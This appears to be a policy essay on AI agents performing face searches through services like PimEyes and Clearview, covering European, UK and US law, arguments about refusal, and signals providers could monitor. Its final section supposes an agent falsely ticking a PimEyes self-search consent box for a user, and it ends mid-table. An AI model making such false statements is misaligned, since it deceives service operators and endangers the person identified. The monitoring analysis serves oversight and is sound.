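Since 2 February 2025, Article 5 of the EU's AI Act has banned the sale and use of AI systems that "create or expand facial recognition databases through the untargeted scraping of facial images" from the internet or security cameras. The maximum fine is €35 million or 7% of a company's worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

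A service that crawls the web for every face it can find fits this description closely. The man and his agent do not, because they only search an existing index. Even if the service adds the photo he uploads to its index, he chose that photo deliberately, so "untargeted" describes the upload poorly. Article 5 is therefore a strong argument against the service but a weak one against the agent's provider.

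### European decisions on Clearview and PimEyes

European regulators had penalised Clearview under the GDPR before the AI Act applied. In 2022 the Italian, Greek and French authorities each fined it €20 million. In September 2024 the Dutch authority fined it €30.5 million for what it called an "illegal database", according to Claims Journal's *Clearview AI Fined $33.7M by Dutch Data Protection Watchdog Over ‘Illegal Database’* (2024). Biometric Update's *Dutch data regulator fines Clearview AI €30M, wants personal liability for CEO* reported that the Dutch authority also threatened further penalties of more than €5 million if Clearview did not comply.

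Clearview argued that it served only police and intelligence agencies. According to Pinsent Masons, the Dutch authority rejected this defence because Clearview had built the database as a private company. Clearview didn't object to the decision, so it can no longer appeal, but its chief legal officer called the fine "unenforceable".

The Dutch authority also warned Dutch companies that using Clearview's services is banned. A business that connects an agent to an unlawful face search index therefore can't assume that only the index's owner is at risk.

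Austria's regulator took a narrower approach. It ordered Clearview to delete one complainant's data and appoint an EU representative, but imposed no fine or general ban, according to IAPP's *Austria's DPA rules on Clearview AI's data processing*. Other Austrians would apparently have to file their own complaints.

PimEyes has had less legal trouble, although anyone can use it. In July 2020 someone complained to the Hamburg data protection authority, which took more than five years to decide. The Austrian privacy group noyb, which represented the complainant, describes the outcome in *No action taken against PimEyes*. It says the authority considers PimEyes' practices unlawful but sent the company only an "information letter", because PimEyes seems to be in Dubai and doesn't answer enquiries. During the case PimEyes also gave addresses in Poland, the Seychelles and Belize.

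The authority had already expressed doubts in August 2022, when it argued in a call that it could not enforce a decision, according to a log kept by noyb. In October 2023 noyb sent the authority information from the Polish company register.

Noyb sued the Hamburg data protection authority on 30 April 2026, according to MLex's *Noyb sues Hamburg data watchdog over lack of action against PimEyes* (2026). It wants the authority to consider measures that don't depend on PimEyes' cooperation, such as freezing money in Europe or ordering the company's suppliers to delete data. An AI provider with an office in Dublin is much easier for a regulator to act against than a company with a changing address, even if the provider's legal responsibility is less clear.

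### The UK case against Clearview

The most detailed litigation is British and concerns whether a privacy regulator has jurisdiction over a foreign face search service. In May 2022 the UK Information Commissioner fined Clearview £7,552,800 and ordered it to stop collecting UK residents' data and to delete what it had. The Commissioner alleged, among other breaches, that Clearview had violated Article 9, had not met its duty to inform people, and had infringed their rights to see and erase their data. Clearview had no UK office, although British clients had run 721 searches during a trial of the service in 2019 and 2020.

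The GDPR applies to a foreign company if its data processing is related to monitoring how people behave inside the territory. In October 2023, the First-tier Tribunal found that Clearview's clients monitored people in this way and that Clearview's processing was related to that monitoring. But it ruled that the regulator had no power over Clearview because the clients were foreign law enforcement and security bodies.

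The tribunal also said that identifying someone would not by itself count as monitoring, but that finding out where she is, what she does or whom she spends time with would, even on a single occasion. On that view, an agent that finds only the woman's name has not monitored her, but one that goes on to find her address probably has.

On 6 October 2025 the Upper Tribunal overturned the ruling and gave monitoring a broader meaning. It held that automatically collecting and sorting data can count as monitoring if the company does it with later profiling in mind. The judges compared this to a hotel that records its lobby: the hotel is monitoring its guests even if nobody watches the recording. They pointed to Clearview's material on one man, which included police mugshots and images of him smoking and drinking, with a possible partner, with the same child over time, and with a handgun in his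 belt. Clearview had sorted all this before any client needed to search for him.

The judges also held that a company's processing can be "related to" monitoring by someone else. The law firm Stephenson Harwood (2025) noted that this matters for overseas companies that facilitate their customers' processing. These might include a foreign AI provider whose agent profiles someone in Britain, but that would extend the ruling, which dealt only with a company that had built the index itself.

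Clearview got permission to appeal in December 2025, according to ICO's *UK Upper Tribunal hands down judgment on Clearview AI Inc* (2025), a statement by the regulator. The Court of Appeal listed the case for 19 to 21 October 2026, and no judgment had been reported by the end of that month. (The regulator had become the Information Commission on 30 September, with a board in place of a single commissioner, as Dechert (2026) reported.)

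*Clearview AI faces Court of Appeal test of 7.5m pound UK fine* (Rijo, 2026) lists the three questions before the court: whether Clearview itself monitors behaviour, whether its processing is related to its clients' monitoring, and whether working for foreign states puts it outside the law's scope. The account comes from the written argument of Privacy International, a charity that supports the regulator. The charity argues that if Clearview itself monitors people, the appeal must fail whoever its clients are.

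Clearview replies that gathering and organising pictures is not monitoring, and that UK law covers only companies that do the monitoring themselves. It also says the deletion order would put it out of business, according to Biometric Update's *Clearview AI spars with UK ICO over facial recognition as monitoring*. Its lawyer told the court that 190 of its 236 clients are police, federal investigative or military bodies, and that the rest also work in law enforcement or national security.

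If Clearview wins only because of its government clients, the ruling will do little to help PimEyes, which sells to the public. If it wins on the meaning of "monitoring", PimEyes could use the same argument. If the regulator wins, the case goes back to the First-tier Tribunal, which still has to decide whether Clearview broke the rules and should pay the fine.

### Illinois and the rest of the United States

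The best-known American law is the Illinois Biometric Information Privacy Act of 2008. Before a private entity obtains a scan of someone's face geometry, it must tell the person in writing what it is collecting and why, and get a written release. The Act counts individuals as private entities and has no household exemption. People can sue for $1,000 over a negligent violation or $5,000 over an intentional or reckless one.

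If the train had been in Chicago, the woman's clearest claim would be against the face search service. The Act excludes photographs from its definition of a biometric identifier, but federal judges in Illinois have allowed claims over face scans made from photographs. The man and his agent send a photo and get back links, so they may never possess a scan. To sue the AI provider, the woman would have to argue that it had "otherwise obtained" one through the service. An operator that computed face templates on its own servers could not argue that it never possessed a scan.

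Damages can still be large, but a 2024 amendment limits each person to one recovery instead of one for every scan. On 1 April 2026, a federal appeals court applied the amendment to pending cases, according to Sidley's *Seventh Circuit Limits Potential Damages Under BIPA, Holds 2024 Amendment Applies Retroactively* (2026). A woman whose face was searched fifty times could therefore recover only once from the same company.

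The same court has let a class of more than 100,000 people sue Amazon over its "Virtual Try-On" tool, as Duane Morris' *Seventh Circuit Affirms Certification Of BIPA Class Comprised Of Customers Who Used* (2025) reported. At $1,000 to $5,000 each, 100,000 people could claim $100 million to $500 million. The court has not found that Amazon broke the law. Amazon could have asked its customers for a release, but an agent has no practical way to get one from a stranger on a train.

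The Upper Tribunal's judgment lists measures that Clearview took after its May 2022 settlement with the American Civil Liberties Union, such as blocking photos whose location data pointed to Illinois and refusing to compute vectors from photos at web addresses containing "Chicago". These crude filters can miss a photo of an Illinois resident taken on holiday in Spain.

A separate national class action against Clearview is unresolved after an appeals court threw out the approval of its settlement on 13 July 2026 (Judge Hamilton, *In re Clearview AI, Inc. Consumer Privacy Litigation*). Clearview had agreed to give the class and its lawyers a stake equivalent to 23% of the company's value, payable if the company was sold or listed on the stock market. Public Citizen, which represented two objectors, complained that the deal made people endorse the activity they were suing over and did nothing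 to stop it.

The court objected to the process behind the Clearview AI settlement, according to Biometric Update's *Court rejects deal, reopens Clearview AI lawsuit over biometric data collection*. Illinois residents were to get ten shares each, people in New York, California and Virginia five, and everyone else one. When all eight original class representatives rejected the deal, the lead lawyers replaced them with four people from one of the favoured groups. The court found no inherent problem with giving class members a stake in the company or with the lack of an order to stop scraping. The decision doesn't settle whether Clearview's scraping was lawful.

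Other states offer less protection. Texas requires a business to give notice and get consent before it captures biometric identifiers for a commercial purpose, but only the state's attorney general can sue. Virginia requires consent for processing sensitive data, including biometric data, but its definition of biometric data leaves out data generated from photographs, such as the templates that face search services make.

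The United States has no general federal law on biometric data or privacy. The Federal Trade Commission can act against unfair or deceptive business practices. In 2023 it barred the pharmacy chain Rite Aid from using facial recognition for five years after false matches led staff to accuse innocent customers. That power applies to businesses, so it would not cover the man on the train.

| Authority and date | Company | Finding and penalty | Status |
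| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Italian, Greek and French regulators, 2022 | Clearview | GDPR breaches; €20 million each | Clearview disputes that the GDPR applies to it |
| UK Information Commissioner, May 2022 | Clearview | GDPR breaches; £7,552,800 and a deletion order | Court of Appeal judgment on jurisdiction awaited |
| Illinois state court, May 2022 | Clearview | Settlement without a finding; limits on sales and an opt-out | In force |
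| Dutch regulator, September 2024 | Clearview | Illegal database; €30.5 million | No appeal possible; Clearview calls it unenforceable |
| US appeals court, July 2026 | Clearview | No finding on scraping; settlement approval thrown out | Back before the lower court |
| Hamburg regulator, complaint of July 2020 | PimEyes | Considers the service unlawful; no penalty | Lawsuit against the regulator since April 2026 |

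### Where the law leaves the choice to the provider

An agent's provider can rarely tell which of these laws protects the person in the photo. The user's location is a poor guide, since a man in Texas can upload a picture of a woman from Hamburg. The provider would often learn where she lives only after the search had identified her. It therefore has to choose between one rule for everyone and local rules that it can't apply reliably.

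In the EU and the UK, a provider has good legal reasons to stop its agents from using services that scrape faces without consent. The provider could be a joint controller of the upload, and regulators already consider the best-known indexes unlawful. In American states without a biometric law, the same upload may be lawful for everyone involved, so the provider can largely decide whether to allow it.

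A user handoff leaves the provider with even more discretion. The agent handles no biometric data, so Article 9's rules on faces and the Illinois Act largely don't apply to what it does. The name and address are still personal data under the GDPR, but the man may be exempt.

The law can also be more permissive than a provider's policy. The GDPR requires member states to make exemptions for journalism where these are needed to protect free expression. A reporter may therefore sometimes lawfully identify a man in a video of an assault, but the GDPR doesn't require an AI company to help her.

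## Arguments for and against refusing

A provider has three broad options for handling face search. Its agents can refuse every face search on a real person. They can decide based on consent and purpose, which would let a woman look for her own photos but stop a man from identifying a stranger he photographed on a train. Or they can run any search the user could lawfully run alone.

### Who supports each rule

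Woodrow Hartzog, a law professor, and Evan Selinger, a philosopher, come closest to arguing that agents should always refuse. In *Normalizing Facial Recognition Technology and The End of Obscurity*, Hartzog calls facial recognition the most dangerous surveillance tool ever invented and argues that a ban is the only appropriate response. He is addressing lawmakers, not AI companies, but someone who thinks the technology shouldn't exist has little reason to want agents to use it. He objects even to harmless uses because he thinks they get people used to facial recognition and so make mass surveillance more likely.

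PimEyes requires users to search only for themselves or for people who have consented, which is the simplest version of the consent rule. Its owner, Giorgi Gobronidze, calls this "ethical use", according to Biometric Update's *PimEyes owner insists on ‘ethical use’ of facial recognition search site*. Anthropic's usage policy also gives weight to purpose. A rule based on purpose can allow some searches without consent, such as a reporter's search for a violent policeman, and forbid some that a consent rule would allow.

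It is harder to find anyone who openly defends the lawful-use rule for AI agents. OpenAI (2025) rejects it in the October 2025 version of the Model Spec, which sets out how its models should behave. Models must decline requests for a person's private or sensitive details, including details already on the web. The rule's best spokesman is again Gobronidze, who argued in *The user is the stalker, not the search engine*, a 2022 interview with netzpolitik.org, that the technology can do no harm while people are simply looking for public websites and their photos. So he asks his customers to follow the consent rule but defends his company with something close to the lawful-use rule.

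### "A few clicks away"

The main argument against refusing is that it protects hardly anyone. The New York Times' *A face search engine anyone can use is alarmingly accurate* (2022) reported that a PimEyes customer needed only to pay $29.99 a month, tick a box and wait a few seconds. Gobronidze makes a similar argument about PimEyes, his own company. He told netzpolitik.org that a stalker will stalk "with or without PimEyes", and that if PimEyes disappeared, there would still be copies of it.

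This is an argument about marginal risk, the harm a tool adds beyond what people could already do without it. *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues, 2024) proposed a framework for assessing this risk in AI models that anyone can download. It found too little research to characterise the risk well for several kinds of misuse, including cyberattacks and bioweapons. There also seems to be no published comparison of how well people can identify someone through face search with and without an agent.

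Such a study would need to measure how many searches happen only because an agent is available. For example, suppose 1,000 people each want to know where a stranger lives, and 100 of them would search without an agent, while 600 would search with one. Refusing would protect the 500 strangers who would be found only with an agent's help, but not the 100 who would be found anyway.

However, the 100 determined searchers are probably more dangerous than the 500 who would give up if refused. If 20 of the 100 and 10 of the 500 went on to cause serious harm, refusal would prevent five sixths of the identifications but only a third of the serious harm. The marginal-risk argument is therefore stronger for committed stalkers than for people acting on impulse, such as a man who is angry with a woman he has just met in a bar.

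Gobronidze's experience suggests that small obstacles deter some users. He said PimEyes lost some customers and became less attractive to "some type of audience" after it put its full results behind a paywall and stopped including social media. He also claimed that stalkers don't buy the most expensive plan, then about 370 euros a month, because nobody would pay that much for public information. In both cases he assumes that cost and inconvenience put stalkers off, which is hard to reconcile with his claim that they would manage with or without PimEyes.

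If a stalker can easily search PimEyes himself, an agent's refusal does little to protect other people. It also does little to burden a woman looking for her own photos, because she can search just as easily. Anyone who argues that refusals are futile against stalkers but a serious burden on everyone else has to explain why using PimEyes directly is easy for one group and hard for the other. A stalker may be more persistent, for example, and a blind user may struggle with a page of faces. Without such a difference, easy access to PimEyes makes the decision whether to refuse less important but doesn't favour either side.

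#### What to compare an agent with

Any estimate of marginal risk depends on the baseline. *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting* separates a world without modern AI systems from one that already includes the riskiest models available. It finds that AI developers are inconsistent about which they use. An agent that turns a photo into a profile is a large change from a person clicking through search results by hand, but almost no change from a rival's agent that already does this.

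The second comparison lets every company excuse its conduct by citing what the others do. GovAI's *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* describes marginal risk as a sensible measure in general, but discusses safety frameworks that let a company weaken its safeguards if a competitor has released a similar model with weaker ones. Once a few companies have done this, the weakest safeguards become the baseline for every company.

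Small increases in risk also add up. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) calls this a "boiling frog" scenario and says that companies or regulators must first decide how much total risk is tolerable. One firm might make the search faster, another add profiles, and a third work from live video. Each step would be small, but together they would recreate I-XRAY as a consumer product.

*Marginal Risk is BS*, a forum post about the most advanced AI models, objects more bluntly that with only three to ten leading developers, one company's share of the risk must be at least about a tenth of the total. The calculation is rough, but the number of developers also matters for face search. If a handful of companies run most of the agents that people use, their combined refusals would affect far more searches than any one of them could claim to prevent. The right baseline is therefore what a user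 could do without any agent, because the companies can all still choose to refuse.

### The effort that kept people anonymous

The woman on the train stands to lose what Hartzog and Selinger call obscurity, the added safety information has when it is hard to obtain or understand. Northeastern University's *Introduction to Identification Technologies* uses the idea to explain why people have some privacy even in public. Tracking someone down from a face or a voice takes so much effort that it is hardly ever worth it. On this account, the woman had privacy because strangers were unlikely to make that effort, even if her photos weren't secret.

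An agent saves the most effort after the face match. Face search services have already made the match itself quick and simple, so an agent that only uploads the photo saves the user perhaps a minute. Reading the linked pages, choosing between people with similar names, and collecting facts from twenty websites takes a person much longer. Lermen and colleagues estimate that their agent did work that would take a dedicated human investigator hours, and they conclude that practical obscurity no longer protects people who post under pseudonyms. Their agent worked from text, but the work that follows a face match is also mostly reading.

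Profiling therefore adds more marginal risk than matching does, and "a few clicks away" describes the match much better than the profile. Critics of Clearview's prototype make a similar distinction in Gulf News' *This AI can search the web and piece together your life*. They worry less about whether the information is public than about how easily software could gather it.

The upload still matters because without it, a user with only a photo has no name for the agent to research. The upload also gives the woman's picture to another company, which the agent can't undo later.

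One reply is that obscurity was always unfair. Journalists, police and rich people with private investigators could get past it, and an agent gives everyone else the same ability. Gobronidze makes a version of this argument when he says the technology is more dangerous in the hands of a narrow group. He has a point about power, since citizens who want to identify an abusive official may have no other means. But even if everyone can search, whoever searches first has the advantage. The woman on the train gains little from being able to identify the man in return, because she doesn't know he is looking for her.

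### Who is responsible for the match?

Gobronidze compares his company, PimEyes, to a gun maker, which isn't guilty when a customer kills someone. An AI provider could add that it didn't make the gun, since another company's system matched the face. But Gobronidze also accepts that PimEyes has to reduce the risks, so even he doesn't think the comparison removes all responsibility.

Anthropic's constitution, which describes how the company's Claude models should behave, generally treats direct harm as worse than harm that someone else freely commits with Claude's help. For example, a locksmith who breaks into a house is more culpable than one who teaches a lockpicking class to a future burglar. The constitution also counts web searches among Claude's actions, along with the text it writes, so the rules about harm cover the steps an agent takes before it answers.

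An agent that uploads a photo to a face search service is like a locksmith who opens a door because the customer says he lives there. If the customer lied, he deserves most of the blame, but people would still expect the locksmith to have asked for some proof, because the locksmith opened the door himself.

The constitution also holds Claude to a higher standard for things nobody told it to do. That standard applies if the man asks only who the woman is and the agent chooses to run a face search rather than describe the picture or decline. The provider then has a weak case for saying that PimEyes did the identifying, because its own agent chose to send the photo there.

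*The Claws in Plain Sight* (2026), a paper on agents that leak information through their tool calls, argues that an agent allowed to see information isn't automatically allowed to send it to another company's tool, and that each disclosure should suit the recipient and be necessary for the user's task. When the man attaches the photo, he lets the agent look at it, but the woman hasn't agreed to let the agent see or upload it.

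The agent's provider has some responsibility for the search because the agent has read the request and can decline it. PimEyes is responsible too, but that doesn't remove the provider's responsibility. Someone could object that a web browser also transmits the photo when the man visits PimEyes himself, and hardly anyone would blame the browser's maker. But the browser can't recognize that the photo shows a face.

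### Public in one place, private in another

People who defend face search often say that the photos and names were already public. Helen Nissenbaum, a philosopher of technology, developed the best-known answer. In *Privacy as Contextual Integrity* (2004), she asks whether gathering and sharing information suits the context it came from and follows that context's norms. *Privacy*, in *Bit by Bit*, illustrates the idea with medical records. Many patients wouldn't mind their doctor sharing their records with another doctor, but would object if the doctor sold them to a marketing company.

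Under the theory of contextual integrity, whether a flow of information is appropriate depends on who sends it, who receives it, whom it is about, what kind of information it is, and on what terms the sender shares it. Zimmer (2005), in *Privacy as Contextual Integrity (Part 2)*, explains that the theory includes norms about what information is appropriate in a setting and norms about where it may go next. Both kinds of norm apply in public places, so being in public doesn't make every flow of information about a person acceptable.

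The woman on the train might appear on four websites. A wedding photographer's site shows her face and first name to the other guests, and her employer's site gives her full name to clients. A running club's site lists her among the regulars who meet in a certain park on Sunday mornings, and a people-search site has her address. She may be content with each of the first three in its own setting, but a stranger who starts with her face and combines all four can learn where she lives and when she will be out.

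Tsai quotes a commentator who says that people-finding tools "do not seem dangerous in isolation" and that the danger comes from combining them. An agent is built to combine tools. Kaplan (2023) similarly argues in *To be a face in the crowd* that footage of a crowd is more or less anonymous until someone adds facial recognition, after which it can be used to build a detailed profile of each person in it.

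The theory is hard to apply. *Privacy in Context Is Being Overlooked in the Age of General-Purpose LLMs* (2026) points out that attempts to build it into software tend to fix the norms in advance, based on laws, surveys or the designers' own judgement. Laws don't always match what people consider right, and surveys of individual preferences can miss what a society as a whole wants to protect. An agent would have to guess the norms of every setting it takes information from.

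Surveys can still reveal some patterns. In a study summarised by The Living Library, people rated scenarios that varied who received the information (such as a bank, an employer or a friend), whom it concerned and who supplied it. A similar survey could replace some of the guessing about how people feel when a stranger, a date or a reporter finds their name from their face.

Under the theory, the train case is clear because few people think that sharing a carriage entitles someone to their address. Dating is much less clear because some people now expect a match to check them and others would find it creepy. Norms can also change because the technology is available. If enough people search for their dates, searching may come to seem like ordinary caution, which is the process Hartzog fears. A provider that let an agent with many millions of users run these searches would be helping to change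 the norms it claims to follow.

### Harm to someone who wasn't in the photo

Consent and good intentions don't protect people from a wrong match. If the search returns a lookalike, the agent may build a profile of someone who never agreed to the search and has no connection to the user. A rule based only on the interests of the person in the photo doesn't take the lookalike's interests into account.

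An agent can identify the wrong person even when the face match is correct. Romance scammers, for example, often use somebody else's pictures, so a correct match leads to the man in the pictures, who may know nothing about the fraud. If the agent names him as the man the victim has been talking to, a victim who has lost her savings might well contact his employer.

One argument against refusing is that people also misidentify others on their own, and refusing doesn't stop them from trying. A careful agent might do better than an upset person working alone, because it can look for evidence against a match as well as for it. This supports requiring caution from agents that search more than it supports allowing the searches, because agents also increase the number of searches and present the results in confident prose. A person looking at twenty faces can see that a nose doesn't match, but she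 can't make that comparison if the agent gives her only a written answer with a name.

The risk from an error depends on what the agent reports. An agent can help someone who suspects a scam by reporting that the pictures also appear under three other names, without accusing anyone. If it instead reports a name and address and gets them wrong, it can put a bystander in danger.

### Legitimate uses and how far to trust the claims

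The best-supported use is finding one's own images. After Cher Scarlett, the engineer mentioned earlier, found explicit photos of herself through PimEyes, she paid $299.99 a month for its most expensive protection plan to hide them. (Gobronidze says the company refunded her.) According to TRT World, she called the arrangement extortion, because she needed PimEyes only "because PimEyes exists". She is right that the service created part of the problem it charged her to solve. But the photos were on other websites, and without some way of finding them she couldn't have asked anyone to take them down.

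Gobronidze says that his company had taken down more than 10,000 images from other websites by the time of the interview, and that 90 percent of this work involved revenge porn. He also mentions investigative journalists, groups that look for missing people, and organisations working against human trafficking. He has a commercial interest in these claims, and no independent source confirms the numbers. He also counted no crimes committed with PimEyes, apparently because the police had not asked the company for a user's details. That count could miss cases in which a victim doesn't know how a stalker found her and so can't tell the police to ask.

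FaceCheck.ID advertises face search for checking suspected romance scammers and avoiding criminals and "deadbeats", among other uses. The need to check a suspected scammer is real, but an agent can often meet it without face search. Scammers usually copy their pictures, so a reverse image search may find the originals. If it finds nothing, a face search may do better.

Journalists and activists can use face search to identify someone shown abusing power in a video. *Face Recognition for the Masses* reports that activists used PimEyes to try to identify people who had stormed the US Capitol, and that users of the forum 4chan used it to stalk women photographed in public. PimEyes didn't verify the identity of the activists or the 4chan users.

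Searches for missing people are the hardest case because an agent can't tell from the request whether finding the person would put them in danger. A family looking for a confused grandfather has a good reason to search, but a violent man looking for a wife who has fled could describe her in almost the same words. The agent could offer to help the user contact the police or a missing persons charity, which can find someone without telling the user where that person is.

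The strongest argument for helping blind users identify people is equality, since a sighted person who walks into a room sees at once which friends are there. But sighted people recognise only those they know, while a search of billions of web photos can also identify strangers. A tool that matched faces only against friends who had agreed to be included would come closer to what sighted people have. The case for an agent's help with a face search is stronger when a blind person is looking for his own photos online, because he can't check the resulting pictures himself.

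### What an agent can check

A provider could, in principle, check some of these claims. To confirm that a user is searching for her own face, it could ask for a live selfie and compare it with the uploaded photo. But it would then be handling face templates itself and would take on the legal duties that come with them. Gobronidze gives a similar reason for not checking consent, saying that identity checks would turn PimEyes into a "data accumulating monster". This argument is less convincing because, as Pixel Envy notes, PimEyes checks people who want to opt out of its results more strictly than people who want to search.

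A user's claim to be the person in a photo is very weak evidence unless someone checks it. The rules on political persuasion in OpenAI's Model Spec address the same problem. If a model tailored arguments to users based on how they described themselves, anyone could pretend to be the person they wanted to manipulate. A stalker can just as easily claim to be his victim, and he probably has several clear photos of her.

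Consent can be an inadequate safeguard even when the user's claim to have it is true. Selinger and Hartzog (2019), in *The Inconsentability of Facial Surveillance*, call consent a "broken regulatory mechanism" for facial surveillance. They argue that the risks are too opaque for people to judge, and that one person's consent doesn't account for everyone's interest in remaining obscure. In Northeastern University's *How can we protect our privacy in the era of facial recognition?*, Hartzog says he can't imagine people being better off with facial recognition even if it required permission. Nissenbaum (2011), in *A Contextual Approach to Privacy Online*, also criticises reliance on notice and consent.

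These objections are strong against a company that scans a crowd and uses a posted sign as its justification, but less persuasive against a woman who wants to know whether her former boyfriend has posted pictures of her. She knows what the search is for, and the photos already exist. If an agent refuses to search in order to protect society's obscurity, she goes without help for a benefit that goes mostly to other people.

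A user's purpose is even harder to check than their identity. Anthropic's constitution accepts that Claude usually can't verify what users say about themselves, but it gives their reasons some weight, partly because a user who lies takes on some of the blame. That is a fair way to judge Claude afterwards, but it doesn't protect the person being identified, who is in equal danger whoever is to blame.

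The constitution also suggests imagining that 1,000 different users have sent the same message and choosing the best response to all of them. This turns the decision into a policy, and a simple inequality describes it. Let p be the share of those users who would do harm, H the average harm each of them would do with the agent's help, and B the average benefit to each of the others. Both H and B count only what the agent adds to what the user would have managed alone. Helping is worthwhile on balance if

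(1 − p) × B > p × H, or equivalently p < B ÷ (B + H)

If the harm from one stalker is 99 times as large as the benefit to one honest user, the agent should help only if fewer than 1 percent of the people sending a given message are stalkers. Identifying a stranger on a train usually has a small benefit. Returning a scarf, for example, doesn't require the owner's address when the railway has a lost property office. Finding and removing intimate photos of oneself has a much larger benefit, so the agent can tolerate a larger share of impostors. Nobody has measured this share for either request.

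The inequality adds up gains and losses that fall on different people, and not everyone accepts this. Nissenbaum treats public surveillance as a violation of a right. On that view, if a woman never agreed to take part, benefits to a thousand users can't make up for violating hers. Someone who thinks this way will refuse the search on the train however small p is. The train case is one of the easier ones because both approaches lead to refusal.

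Refusing also has drawbacks. According to the constitution, an unhelpful answer is never automatically safe, and an assistant that treats every user with a photo as a stalker insults most of them. The assistant can reduce the insult if it says plainly that it doesn't run face searches on other people, avoids guessing at the user's motives, and suggests something else that might help.

### Upload and profile as separate decisions

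A single rule about "identifying people" covers both whether to send a face to a face search service and whether to collect and combine facts about the person found. Some requests call for only one of these. A woman searching for photos of herself needs only the face search. A tenant who wants to know whether a named landlord has a history of keeping deposits needs some research, but the agent doesn't have to upload a face to do it. An agent that can only allow both or refuse both will fail one of these people.

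The table applies the three rules to six requests. The entries in the middle column hold if the agent has no reason to doubt what the user says.

| Request | Refuse every face search | Decide by consent and purpose | Allow what is lawful |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The user's own face | No upload; explains how to ask websites to remove photos | Upload, ideally after a check; list the pages and help with removal; no wider profile | Upload, and any research the user wants |
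| A dating match | No upload; reverse image search and advice on scams | Strict consent: no upload. With weight on purpose: report whether the pictures appear under other names, but no address | Upload and a background check where the law permits |
| A stranger on a train | No upload | No upload and no profile | Depends on the country or state |
| A public official at an event | No upload; look for the name in the programme or on official pages | Name and public role if the setting makes the role clear; nothing about home or family | Upload, and research from public sources |
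| A name the user already got from PimEyes | No face search left to refuse; a broader rule would also refuse the profile | Facts about work or public conduct if the purpose fits; no home address | Research as for any other name |
| An investigator's product with vetted users | No upload | Upload and research within a recorded purpose, with a human check of each match | Upload and research if the operator's use is lawful |

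The rules differ most on the first and last requests. The biggest drawback of blanket refusal is that it turns away the woman looking for her own photos. The lawful-use rule can instead permit too much, because it protects the stranger on the train only as far as local law does, and the law differs between Hamburg and Dallas.

The consent-and-purpose rule has a gap when the person is a public official. Officials have to accept more scrutiny than other people, but an agent looking at an unknown face doesn't know whether it belongs to an official. If the agent runs a search to find out, the face may turn out to be a private guest's. It therefore has to rely on what the picture shows, such as a person speaking at a podium under a ministry's logo. Even then, the agent should report only what relates to the official's role. OpenAI's Model Spec, for example, says the model should give a mayor's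 office phone number but withhold the mayor's personal number.

A rule about faces alone doesn't cover the name from PimEyes, because the face search has already happened and the only remaining decision is about the profile. The Model Spec makes an exception for private information that the user supplies, such as an alumni directory. A model may reformat or summarise it because the user already has it, but may not use a link or a title from the user to retrieve private information. An agent following this distinction would tidy up a page that the man pasted in, which gives him little extra help, but wouldn't follow a PimEyes link to find the woman's address, which would help him much more.

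### Middle courses

One compromise is to run the search but withhold addresses. Where people-search sites are cheap, this delays a determined stalker by only a few minutes, because he can use the name to look up the address. The compromise works better in countries without such sites, and it would also work better if the agent withheld the name and answered a narrower question. For a suspected scammer, it could say only whether the same face appears under different names. This would reduce the harm from the profile, but not the harm from uploading the person's photo to the search service.

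Asking why a user wants someone identified takes little effort and lets an honest user explain. OpenAI and Anthropic seem to disagree about asking such questions. The Model Spec says in its section on illicit behaviour that a model should never ask about a user's intent in order to decide whether to refuse. Anthropic, as described earlier, reported it as an improvement when a model asked what a requested item was for. OpenAI's position makes sense for a question about chemistry, where asking doesn't stop a liar from getting the answer and makes an honest person feel accused. Face search is different because the purpose can change the task. Someone returning a scarf can leave it with the railway, and someone with a complaint can write to the company. In the example about the mayor, the Model Spec offers to help through official channels if the user explains why he wants to get in touch. An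 agent could therefore ask what the user is trying to achieve and help with that, without treating the answer as sufficient reason to upload the photo.

A provider could also reserve face search for vetted operators, such as a newspaper or a charity that looks for missing people. The operator would check its users, limit what they search for and keep records. A general assistant can't do any of this when a stranger gives it a photo. Vetting keeps out most casual misuse, but the provider approves the organisation rather than each search, so a police officer with a legitimate login can still look up a former girlfriend.

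PimEyes's experience is a small warning about relying on a select group of customers. Gobronidze said that stalkers wouldn't pay for its most expensive plan. He then said that the plan had about 150 subscribers, among them journalists and media agencies, and that PimEyes had recently banned 25 accounts on it for suspicious activity. That is about one in six or seven, depending on whether the 150 includes the banned accounts. Some may only have been sharing a login, but the company still had to monitor the plan's subscribers.

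## How providers can detect identification done by an outside tool

A provider that forbids some face searches has to detect them, ideally before the agent sends the photo to the face search service. The service does the matching on its own computers, but the agent leaves traces before and after the match. The later traces are usually better evidence, but by then the service already has the photo.

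### What a provider can observe

Take the man who attaches a photo of a woman on a train and asks who she is. If his agent does the whole job, the provider can observe up to seven things, roughly in this order:

1. **A face in the input.** Software can detect that a picture contains a face without working out whose it is. This is very weak evidence, because people upload family photos and holiday pictures all day.
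2. **An upload to a known face search address.** If the agent is about to send an image to PimEyes, the provider has a last chance to stop it.
3. **A tool's name and description.** A developer has to tell the model what each tool does. "Finds other photos of the same person" is clear, but "image lookup" could mean face search or reverse image search.
4. **A results page in the trajectory.** Rows of similar faces with links to their sources are easy to recognise, even if the service is new.
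5. **A name that first appears after the match.** If the user typed "Is this really Daniel Moore?", the agent was checking a name. If the name first occurs on a page that the agent opened from the face search results, the agent has identified someone.
6. **Follow-up searches for an address or relatives.** These suggest that the user wants to find the person, not just learn who she is.
7. **The same pattern over many faces in one account.** One search could have many explanations, but fifty searches for fifty different women have fewer.

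Prompts on the face search site can also help providers detect identification. *Anyone can use this powerful facial-recognition tool*, a CNN Business report carried by ABC 17 News, describes a pop-up that sometimes appeared before a PimEyes search and required the reporter to tick a box agreeing to use a photo of her own face. If an agent ticks that box for a user who has just asked "who is she?", the trajectory contains a false statement that a reviewer can check.

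No single signal proves misuse. A woman looking for explicit photos of herself would produce the first, second and fourth signals, and the fifth if one of the pages gives her name. But she has little reason to search for her own address, so the sixth signal distinguishes her from the man on the train better than the first five do.

### Which signals survive in each arrangement

An upload by an agent leaves the most traces, but how easily the provider can read them depends on who runs the browser. OpenAI can compare the addresses that ChatGPT agent opens with its list of blocked sites. Anthropic's computer use feature for developers gives Claude 17 basic actions, such as clicking, typing and taking a screenshot, according to the company's documentation page *Computer use tool*. But the developer's own application carries out these actions, in an environment that the developer controls.

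The provider therefore receives a request to click on a certain spot, with no label to show that the click will send a photo to PimEyes. The evidence is in the screenshots. Anthropic's *What personal data will be processed by Computer use?* explains that the model works by interpreting screen content, so a monitor could read the same screenshots. Reading them takes more computing than checking a web address against a list.

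| Signal | Agent upload | Operator tool | User handoff | Local run |
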